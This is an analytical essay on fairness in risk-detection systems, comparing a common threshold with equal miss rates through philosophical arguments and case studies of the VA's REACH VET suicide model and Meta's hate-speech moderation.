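Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that fairness usually requires a common threshold, regardless of how many people it finds. Any decision based on uncertain evidence exposes people to mistakes, and a fair procedure sets the threshold by giving proper weight to the interests of everyone exposed. If errors are equally bad for both groups, making it harder for one group's members to get a review treats their misses as less serious. Sharad Goel, in a talk abstract posted as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, recommends a similar rule: "treat similarly risky people similarly".

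*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots, Goel and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the point with diabetes screening, using risks estimated for 18,000 Americans from their age, body mass index and race. Screening benefits patients on average if their risk is above 1.5%. At that threshold, doctors would miss 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. To bring both miss rates to 0.7%, they would need thresholds of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Doctors would then screen White patients with a risk of 1.2%, although screening does them more harm than good on average, and would not screen Asian patients with a risk of 2%, who would benefit on average. A shortage of tests can't justify this, because the country could afford to screen every adult.

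In this example, parity would also shift screening toward White patients, who have the higher miss rate because diabetes is less common among them. In Coley's study of suicide risk, Black patients instead had the lower base rate and the higher miss rate. Parity helps whichever group has the higher miss rate, which may not be a disadvantaged group.

### Long's case against equal error rates

Long's main argument concerns false alarms. For example, a teacher marks papers from two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. In section 1, two of the 20 papers that deserve an A get a B (10%), compared with four of the 10 in section 2 (40%).

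Filbert, one of the four wronged students in section 2, complains that the marking was unfair to that section. Long replies that Filbert has every right to complain about the mistake, but no reason to wish he were in section 1, where the marking was the same. Long argues more generally that a group's members have no complaint based on its higher error rate if that rate gives them no reason to wish they belonged to another group, and that the unequal rates are not unfair if nobody has such a complaint.

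Equalizing the rates would also have odd results. The teacher would have to raise marks in section 2 only because more of its papers deserved a B. Or suppose a court used COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false alarm rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants at the same risk got paid.

Long suspects that equal error rates seem fair because people are thinking of cases where the decision-maker knows who qualifies. For example, if the organizers of a caving trip know that 150 people are short enough to go but have room for only 120, they should hold a lottery that gives men and women the same chance. A court or a safety team doesn't know who qualifies, so it can equalize the chances only by treating people differently when the evidence about them is the same.

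### Does the argument apply to misses?

Long says that analogous arguments apply to misses, and two of them clearly do. In the earlier example with 1,600 reviews, equalizing miss rates moves reviews from people with a 10% risk to people with a 0.5% risk because of their group, which is at least as odd as changing the marks. The lottery comparison also applies. If the operator knew which 340 people were in danger but could help only 248, a lottery would give each of them a 73% chance, whatever their group. But the operator has to search for these people, and a search finds fewer of them where danger is rarer.

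The argument about Filbert is less convincing for misses, because it assumes that belonging to another group would not have changed the result. In Pfohl and colleagues' simulation where only the base rates differed, the best group-aware model gave the same evidence a lower score if it came from the group where harm was rarer. Someone in that group who is in danger has good reason to wish they belonged to the other one. So does someone who uses an idiom the classifier doesn't recognize, since they would probably have expressed themselves differently if they had grown up in the other group.

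Long could answer that these people are really objecting to the use of group membership or to a poor classifier, and that unequal miss rates are only a symptom. Long accepts that people can complain about a system that is less accurate than it could be. That complaint supports improving the classifier, but it doesn't show that the operator should equalize miss rates in the meantime.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, offers an example in which group membership has no effect at all. Each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then goes to one of two rooms at random. A program predicts heads for every coin with a chance above 50%:

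| | Coins | Heads | Heads the program missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 | 1 |
| Room B | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% | 10 | 4 |

The base rates are equal, but the miss rates are 10% and 40%. The program uses the only relevant evidence and ignores the rooms. Hedden therefore concludes that unequal miss rates don't make a prediction unfair, although they may be evidence that something else makes it unfair.

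Hedden acknowledges that race and gender, unlike rooms, affect people's lives and the data about them. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes a reply that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden's conclusion is also about predictions, not the decisions that follow. Hedden mentions separate thresholds as one possible response to injustice elsewhere in society, so a safety team could accept the coin argument and still use separate thresholds.

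Hedden and Long require calibration because they think a score should mean the same thing for every group. Hu disputes this in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024). Everyone belongs to many groups, and an imperfect score can't be calibrated for all of them. For example, a self-harm score might be calibrated for teenagers and for Portuguese speakers but too low for Portuguese-speaking teenagers. Whether two people count as equally risky therefore depends partly on which groups the operator checked.

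### Equal protection for people in danger

The case for equal miss rates starts from the fact that people in danger need help whatever their score. They often can't control how much evidence of the danger reaches the operator. For example, patients with little access to mental health care have few signs of risk in their records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in lending, where reliable borrowers from poor neighbourhoods struggle to show that they are reliable.

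*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) comes closest to a full defence of error-rate measures. Hellman argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness is mostly about how we treat people. Hellman judges treatment by comparing the ratio of false alarms to misses in each group. If a court jails many harmless people in one group to avoid missing one dangerous person, but does not do so in another group, it may care less about the first group's freedom.

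However, Hellman treats a difference in the ratio of false alarms to misses as a reason for suspicion, not as unfairness in itself, because the ratio also depends on the base rate. In the two-group example, the common threshold produces about 23 false alarms for every miss in group A and 7 in group B. An auditor might suspect that the operator cares less about finding people in B, but the operator applied the same standard to both groups.

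Hellman's main remedy is for courts to make the tool more accurate, rather than to require parity. If necessary, Hellman would let the tool use race to determine which other facts are informative. Unstable housing, for instance, may predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people. Hellman and Long disagree about what error rates mean, but both could support training a classifier to recognize group B's idiom before changing its thresholds.

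### The levelling-down objection

An operator can equalize miss rates by letting group A's rate rise to B's 50%. In the two-group example, this would add 78 misses in A without finding anyone new in B.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made this kind of case famous as the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would improve things in one respect, even though it would help no blind person. Many people find that absurd. An egalitarian can reply that a change may be better in one respect and still terrible overall, so people who value equality can still oppose the blinding.

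In 2023 Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell applied the objection to machine learning. They argued that developers often reach parity by making the better-served group worse off, and should instead set a minimum performance standard for every group. Parity with 1,600 reviews is close to pure levelling down. Group B does gain, but nearly all of the gap closes because group A's miss rate rises.

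One reply is that parity encourages operators to improve their scores, as Hardt and colleagues argued about lenders. The example gives this some support. Learning group B's idiom prevents 5 misses under a common threshold but about 45 under parity, so an operator who cares about misses has about nine times as much to gain from learning it under parity. Until the scores improve, though, parity keeps adding misses.

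A minimum standard could provide the same encouragement without that loss. Suppose a regulator required the operator to miss no more than 40% of the people in danger in any group. Even if the operator used all 1,600 reviews on group B, it would still miss 44% of them, so it couldn't comply by taking reviews from A. Learning the idiom would bring B's miss rate down to 34%. But if the limit were 46%, the operator could comply by moving slightly more reviews than parity requires, which would do slightly more damage than parity does.

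### Priority for the worst-served group

Parfit also described a view that avoids levelling down. On this view, benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but equality has no value of its own, so making group A worse off without helping B is simply bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related position defended by Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, who consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it for that group without unreasonably compromising predictions for others.

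Whether a loss in total benefit is unreasonable depends on how much equality it gains. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss their hearings and go to jail. Half of the 10,000 people with court dates were Black, and they lived farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money as efficiently as possible got 730 additional people to court and gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving Black residents half of the rides reduced the number of additional people who got to court to 710.

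The researchers described a similar choice to 144 Americans. Only 19% preferred the policy that minimized total incarceration, and the most common choice was to divide the rides in proportion to the population. But in the simulation, dividing the rides equally reduced the benefit by less than 3%. In the two-group example, parity reduces the number of people found from 248 to 182, a loss of 27%, and the survey doesn't show whether people would accept a loss that large.

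### The harm an error does to each group

Another approach is to equalize the expected harm from errors instead of how often they occur. Ramnarayan (2018) proposes this in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, pointing out that refusing a loan to a poor applicant who would have repaid it does more damage than refusing one to a rich applicant. Under this approach, if a miss hurts members of one group twice as much, their miss rate should be half as high.

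Long also allows different thresholds when errors hurt one group more, but sets them by weighing the harm of each error, whereas Ramnarayan makes the groups' average harm equal. Suppose that, in the two-group example, a miss is twice as bad in group B as in group A. Weighing the harm would change nothing, because moving reviews to B is justified only if a miss there is more than 20 times as bad. Equalizing the average harm would require miss rates of about 88% in A and 44% in B, leaving about 257 of the 340 people undetected.

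Even when every miss is equally bad, equal harm can mean different things. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) imagine a judge whose errors harm only defendants who stay in prison although they would not have reoffended. If defendants who would not reoffend face the same error rate in each group, their expected harm is equal. They conclude that the judge doesn't discriminate, even though the "high risk" label is less reliable for one group. But they note that the result may change if the harm is averaged over all defendants, including those who would reoffend.

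For misses, the choice of average can reverse the verdict:

| | Missed among people in danger (A / B) | Missed per 10,000 members (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Common threshold | 18% / 50% | 44 / 48 |
| Parity | 46% / 46% | 113 / 45 |

Under a common threshold, an average member of either group is about equally likely to be in danger and go undetected. Equal miss rates make this more than twice as likely in A as in B. A defender of equal protection would say the first column matters more, because only people in danger need the detector's help.

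### Is there really a trade-off?

Some critics argue that developers need not choose between fairness and accuracy. Cofone (2025), in the draft paper *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that accuracy depends on what developers decide to predict. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but developers train their tools on arrests, and police arrest Black people more readily. A change that makes a tool worse at predicting arrests may therefore make it better at predicting crime. Developers can also often find several equally accurate models that distribute their errors differently, and choose the fairest.

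People who favour a common threshold can accept much of this. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that a model trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes underestimated risk for every group compared with a model that also used blood tests, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. They recommend choosing a better label. Long similarly sees the use of arrests as a source of miscalibration that courts should correct directly. Equalizing error rates might move decisions in the right direction, but not necessarily by the right amount.

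Cofone accepts that fairness and accuracy can trade off if the label closely matches the real goal, the label is unbiased and the definition of fairness doesn't involve accuracy. The last condition is doubtful. Cofone counts equal error rates as a definition that involves accuracy and infers that pursuing them doesn't reduce accuracy, but in the two-group example, equalizing miss rates adds 66 misses even though the labels are perfect. Biased labels could reverse this result only if the true rate of harm in B's lowest band were above 10% instead of 0.5%. A much smaller error would be enough where the two groups' thresholds are close together.

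Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes the broader criticism that an algorithm's statistical properties are only vaguely connected to what happens to people. A lower miss rate does little for group B if the helpline's staff don't speak its language. Hedden adds that the best remedy may lie outside the algorithm. A city worried that a congestion charge hurts poor drivers can keep the charge and cut their taxes, and a safety team could likewise pay for outreach in group B. But outreach also costs money, and a team with 1,600 reviews still has to decide how to allocate them.

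### Where the disagreement remains

Suppose the labels are correct, the scores are as good as anyone can make them, every miss is equally bad, and there are still too few reviewers. Is a person in danger in group B entitled to the same chance of detection as one in group A? On Long's view, that person is entitled only to the same treatment as anyone with the same evidence of risk. Honoring a stronger claim would take reviews from people who are more likely to be in danger. A defender of equal protection would answer that the person in B is in just as much danger as the person in A, and that the evidence may be weak because institutions have neglected the group.

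Anyone who accepts that people have a claim to equal chances of detection must also decide how many extra misses that claim can justify. If you were one of the 340 people in danger and didn't know your group, you would have a 27% chance of being missed under a common threshold and a 46% chance under parity, so a common threshold would be safer. If you cared only about the worse-off group, you would choose parity, because group B's chance of being missed would fall from 50% to 46%. Most people would probably want some equality, but with fewer extra misses than parity causes here. Even someone who placed little value on equality could have accepted parity in the Kansas outreach programme, where it barely changed the number of people reached.

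## How safety teams choose in practice

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, have left a fairly full public record of how they deal with unequal errors. Both started by deciding how many flags they could handle or how bad a wrong flag would be, rather than trying to equalize miss rates. They examined differences between groups later, usually after outsiders complained.

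### A fixed list at every hospital

Since 2017 the VA has run a programme called REACH VET to find patients at high risk of suicide. Every month a model uses health records to estimate each patient's chance of dying by suicide in the next 30 days, and the programme flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each of 141 facilities. A coordinator then tells each flagged patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's care and tries to get in touch, for example to write a safety plan (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*).

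The VA therefore equalizes the share of patients it flags at each facility. A facility with many high-risk patients needs a stricter cutoff to stay at 0.1%, so it does not flag some patients whom another facility would. By the exchange argument, a single national cutoff should catch more people. But the list averages about 45 patients per facility each month, and the staff who follow up with them work locally. A national list could overload some hospitals and leave coordinators elsewhere with little to do. Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) reports that some coordinators already struggle with large caseloads and small teams.

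### The complaint about women veterans

*V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*, a 2024 investigation by the nonprofit newsroom The Fuller Project, reported that the V.A.'s model favoured White men. Of its 61 variables, some raised the scores of veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but none did the same for any group of women. The model also did not account for military sexual trauma or violence by a partner, both of which researchers have linked to suicide among women veterans.

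Matthew Miller, who runs suicide prevention at the VA, replied that officials had considered sexual trauma but left it out because it was not among the strongest predictors. Being a man, especially a White man, predicted suicide better than clinical factors that affect women. A VA spokesperson later made a similar point in Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024), saying that the model prioritizes only the people at highest risk, though "being male does have a positive value".

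Scoring men higher and leaving out sexual trauma are separate problems. If men are more likely than women with similar records to die by suicide, a calibrated model has to give men higher scores, and flagging more women would mean flagging fewer men at greater risk. But a model that leaves out sexual trauma may give a woman whose trauma puts her in danger a score below her true risk, so including trauma could reduce misses without favouring anyone.

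Miller's explanation doesn't show that trauma was uninformative about women. Women made up only 7% of the veterans on the list in 2017 and 2018, so a variable that greatly improved their scores might have barely changed the model's overall accuracy. The variable could also have improved the scores for men. About one in three women and one in 50 men tell a VA clinician that they experienced sexual trauma in the military. Among roughly nine million patients, 800,000 of them women, that would be about 270,000 women and 160,000 men. Many others never report it, so the variable looks weaker than it is.

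The model may also have been outdated. Its weights dated from 2017, and the suicide rate among women veterans rose 24% between 2020 and 2021, compared with 6% among men. One year's change may be partly chance, but if women's risk was catching up with men's, the old weights would have underestimated it.

The VA declined to give The Fuller Project data on the veterans its formula flagged, so the investigation could show how the formula worked but not how many women it missed.

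### What version 2.0 changed

The VA began using a new model in June 2025, according to McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. The model includes military sexual trauma and partner violence. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), an article on Military.com, reports that the VA also removed race and ethnicity.

Adding trauma could reduce misses because it gives the model new information. Removing race could increase them, unless other variables already provide the same information. If being White used to raise a veteran's score, removing race will move some places on the list from White veterans to others. As with the diabetes and hospital admission models, whether misses then rise depends on whether the old difference reflected real risk.

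Comparing the old and new versions would not settle this, because the VA changed many other things at the same time. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model with 650 predictors, built from the records of more than seven million veterans. The laboratory says the model performs equitably across demographic groups, but gives no miss rates for those groups.

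"Equitably" could mean several things. While developing the new version, the VA said it was checking that candidate models would "fairly estimate suicide risk across key demographic populations". That sounds closer to calibration than to miss-rate parity, so the model could still have a higher miss rate for women than for men.

### How much the list misses

Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, applied the original model to patient records from five months of 2018 and flagged the top 0.1% nationally. They looked separately at veterans who had recently been in jail, in court or in trouble with the police. These are the monthly averages:

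| | All patients | Veterans in the legal system |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6,277,109 | 49,101 |
| Flagged | 6,276 | 739 |
| Suicides within 30 days | 179 | 3.4 |
| Suicides among flagged patients | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Miss rate, suicides | 98.1% | 82.4% |
| Miss rate, suicides and attempts | 85.5% | 71.9% |

The 82.4% miss rate is very uncertain because it is based on only 17 suicides among veterans in the legal system over the five months. The model had flagged three of those veterans.

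The VA's list caught so few people who later died by suicide that dividing its flags differently between groups would raise missed suicides by only 2%, even if the new division caught none of them. The increase in missed attempts could be larger, because the list caught 325 attempts and suicides a month.

Veterans in the legal system attempted or died by suicide about ten times as often as patients overall. The model had a lower miss rate for them than for other patients, even though it had no information about their legal troubles. Equalizing miss rates would therefore take flags away from one of the highest-risk groups in the VA.

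The precision figures instead suggest flagging more veterans in the legal system. Among flagged patients, 6.8% of those in the legal system attempted or died by suicide within a month, compared with 5.0% of the others. If the same difference holds for patients just below the cutoff, the model underestimates the risk for veterans in the legal system, and flagging more of them would reduce total misses while widening the gap in miss rates.

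### Retraining for one group

In *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, the same researchers (Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris, 2025) tried to improve the scores instead. Using data from 2021, they trained one model on all patients and another only on veterans in the legal system. Both models predicted suicide attempts as well as deaths. The researchers let each model flag the same number of veterans in the legal system, about 672 a month, so no other patients lost a place among those flagged.

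The group's own model had a miss rate of 52.7%, compared with 55.1% for the general model. Precision rose from 11.7% to 12.4%, giving about five more correct flags a month. Neither difference was statistically significant. The additional cases the group's model caught were all attempts. Adding four predictors based on clinicians' suggestions, including severe pain and family discord, did not help.

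Even this small gain may not be real, because the researchers tested each model on the same data they had trained it on, where a model can do well by fitting chance patterns. The group's own model was more prone to this because it had only about three attempts or suicides per predictor, compared with about 45 for the general model. Meerwijk and colleagues expect both models to do worse on new patients, but consider the comparison fair because they trained both in the same way.

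Predicting attempts as well as deaths may have made a bigger difference than training a separate model. For veterans in the legal system, the general model had a miss rate of 55.1%, compared with the 71.9% that Harris and colleagues found for the original model, which was trained only on deaths. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different years and defined the group differently, and the original model was tested on data it had not been trained on.

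### Whether a flag prevents suicide

Finding people at risk helps only if the follow-up works. McCarthy and colleagues compared flagged patients with patients just below the cutoff, before and after the programme began. They found that the programme was associated with a 5% reduction in the probability of a recorded suicide attempt over six months, but with no change in deaths.

Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed more patients for up to two years and again found no effect on deaths. After 12 months, the estimated suicide risk was 25% higher with the programme than without it, but the 95% interval ran from 6% lower to 67% higher. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference would take about 1.4 million patients.

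Dent and colleagues suggest that the programme may work less well for some high-risk patients, such as men or people who use more lethal methods. If so, the VA should not rank patients by risk alone. A woman with a slightly lower risk than a man might benefit more from a call, and ranking patients by expected benefit could put more women on the list without a parity requirement. Nobody has yet shown that the programme's effect differs in this way.

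### Facebook's ranking of targets

In 2020 Facebook decided to treat hate speech differently depending on whom it attacked. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) describes internal documents about the overhaul, known as the WoW Project. Under its previous "race-blind" approach, Facebook had in practice been more vigilant about slurs against White users, while deleting innocuous posts by people of colour.

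A later report in the Press Herald, also based on internal documents, says the software detected comments denigrating White people more than attacks on any other group. Facebook's published detection rate did not show this problem. In 2019 the company said its software caught more than 80% of hate speech before users reported it, but that rate covered only hate speech that Facebook eventually removed, so a post that neither the software nor a user reported did not count as a miss.

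Facebook's new policy treated slurs against Black, Muslim, multiracial, Jewish and LGBTQ people as "the worst of the worst", according to Fox Business' *Facebook ditches racially neutral approach to policing hate speech*. The Deccan Herald reported that Facebook classed slurs against White people or men as "low-sensitivity", so it would no longer delete them automatically.

Facebook stopped treating similar words about different groups equally, but it didn't adopt equal miss rates. Its policy resembles the earlier rule of ranking cases by the harm a review would prevent, with severity depending on the target. Facebook would leave up more attacks on White people and men, which it considered less harmful. The change could also have reduced false alarms for people of colour, if many of their deleted posts were harmless remarks about White people or men. The news reports don't give error rates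 before and after the change, so it is unclear how much either group gained or lost.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, many Palestinians complained that Meta was removing their posts. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, called for an independent study, and Meta hired the consultancy BSR to carry it out.

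BSR's 2022 review found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content, and that it probably missed more violations in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis. BSR found no sign that Meta had intended to disadvantage either group.

Meta's Arabic classifier probably worked less well for Palestinian Arabic, a less common dialect. BSR suspected that the classifier had learned from the decisions of reviewers who did not understand the dialect, and that Meta was still sending posts to such reviewers. If so, the reviewers would repeat the classifier's mistakes instead of correcting them.

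The two kinds of error may have hurt some of the same people. False alarms in Arabic silenced Palestinian authors, and missed attacks in Hebrew hurt their targets, who could include Palestinians and Arab citizens of Israel. Meta also missed Arabic incitement against Israelis and wrongly removed some Israelis' posts.

Each mistaken removal added a strike to the author's account, and the strike stayed there if the author did not appeal. Several strikes could make the account harder to find, so a false alarm could do much more harm to a journalist reporting on the violence than the loss of one post.

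BSR could not calculate miss rates because Meta had no specific measure of the violations it missed and no data on how common violations were in Israel and the Palestinian territories. BSR's evidence about Hebrew came from internal documents and interviews. Without base rates, BSR also could not say how much of the difference in enforcement reflected a difference in what people posted.

In its final update, Meta (2025) says it has fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. Since November 2024 it has detected the dialect of Arabic posts and given priority to reviewers likely to understand it. This could reduce both misses and false alarms without changing any group's threshold. But Meta decided not to track the prevalence of attacks on particular groups, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts, because it had other priorities. Without those figures, it can't estimate miss rates by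 targeted group.

### Lower thresholds in October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. Meta responded by lowering its threshold for acting on offensive content from 80% to 40%, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*.

If the scores were calibrated, the break-even formula implies that the 80% threshold made sense if suppressing a harmless comment was four times as bad as leaving up a hateful one. For the new 40% threshold to make sense, it would have to be only two thirds as bad. Meta may well have thought hateful comments were more dangerous during a war. But BSR had warned that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, so a score of 40% may not have meant the same thing for every group.

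*Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a Wall Street Journal report, says that hateful comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, so Meta tightened its filters further, but only there. Muslim employees objected in an internal forum.

The aim was to reduce misses where most seemed to occur, which doesn't require knowing any group's miss rate. The filters were automatic, so they didn't take reviews away from people elsewhere. They helped the people whom the comments would have attacked, but hurt Palestinians by suppressing their harmless comments.

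The size of that harm is unknown. According to The Hill's *Meta automated tools ‘mistakenly’ removed valuable content about Israel-Gaza conflict*, the Oversight Board said the lower thresholds made Meta more likely to remove valuable posts by mistake. Human Rights Watch (2023) collected 1,050 cases of what it considered censorship on Meta's platforms, from more than 60 countries. It acknowledges that the cases may not be representative, so they can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

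When Meta automatically removed videos that matched a bank of known violations, it stopped adding strikes to the accounts that had posted them. This made each false alarm less harmful without changing how many there were. According to the Oversight Board decision in the legal database CYRILLA, Meta meant both the strike policy and the lower thresholds to be temporary, but it had not restored the thresholds by December 11, 2023.

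### Chatbots and age prediction

AI developers weigh one kind of error against the other in age prediction as well as in detecting users at risk of suicide. OpenAI said in September 2025 that when it is unsure of a user's age, it will give them the version of ChatGPT for under-18s. This will lead to more errors for adults who use ChatGPT the way a teenager might, and some will have to prove their age. A teenager mistaken for an adult loses the protections meant for minors, and OpenAI evidently considers that error worse.

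OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal intent combine all weekly users. They measure how common the signs are, so they don't show whether its classifiers miss more people in some languages or age groups.

### Legal limits

American law is usually stricter about treating people differently because of their race or sex than about neutral rules that affect groups unequally. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, for example, bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests for different races or sexes. That ban doesn't cover suicide-risk models, but the VA is a government agency, so the Constitution limits what it can do. Courts let the government classify people by sex only with a strong justification, and by race only if the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A separate threshold for Black veterans would have to meet the test for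 race, and so might a model that used race as a predictor.

Improving a tool is often legally safer than adjusting its results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because few Black candidates scored well enough. The Court said employers may still consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they give it. The case concerned employment, but the same reasoning would favour adding sexual trauma as a factor in a model over lowering the threshold for women.

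In some fields, neutral rules can also be unlawful if they harm one group more than others without sufficient justification. But in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, so companies may face less pressure to look for unequal error rates.

In Europe, teams can find it hard even to measure the gap in miss rates between groups, because EU data protection law generally prohibits processing data about people's race, religion, health or sexual orientation, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Article 10 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added an exception for detecting and correcting bias in "high-risk" systems. To use this exception, a developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. The developer must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the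 bias is corrected.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, but not ordinary content moderation. A platform would therefore probably need another legal basis to compare misses by its users' religion. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems.

These rules matter less when groups are defined by whom a post targets or what language it is in. Wang and Song's test sentences about women, Muslims and other groups, for example, required no data about real users. By contrast, comparing how often a classifier misses suicidal users of different races requires sensitive data about those users.

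### The order of the decisions

The VA and Meta made their most important choices before they considered groups. The VA decided what a flag would trigger, how many patients each hospital would flag, what the model would predict and which records it would use. Questions about women came up only years later, after those decisions had determined most of the misses.

The earlier decision about whom to screen can matter more than adjusting thresholds between groups. Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor who helped build the original model, told Government Executive that the VA could find three times as many of the people who die by suicide, for the same money, by applying another model only to recently hospitalized veterans. That would greatly reduce total misses, but the list would exclude veterans who had not recently been in hospital, which would widen the gap in miss rates between patients with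 and without much recent care.

In 2022, about half of the veterans who died by suicide had received no VA health care or benefits. Changing the threshold can't help people whose records aren't in the model's data, so reaching them would take outreach through other doctors, employers or families.

Operators often measured each group's miss rate last, or not at all. An operator can improve its scores without knowing these rates, as the VA may have done by adding sexual trauma as a factor and Meta by matching reviewers to dialects. But it has to count the harm it misses in each group before it can equalize miss rates or calculate how many extra misses that would cause. Meta considered doing part of this counting and decided against it.
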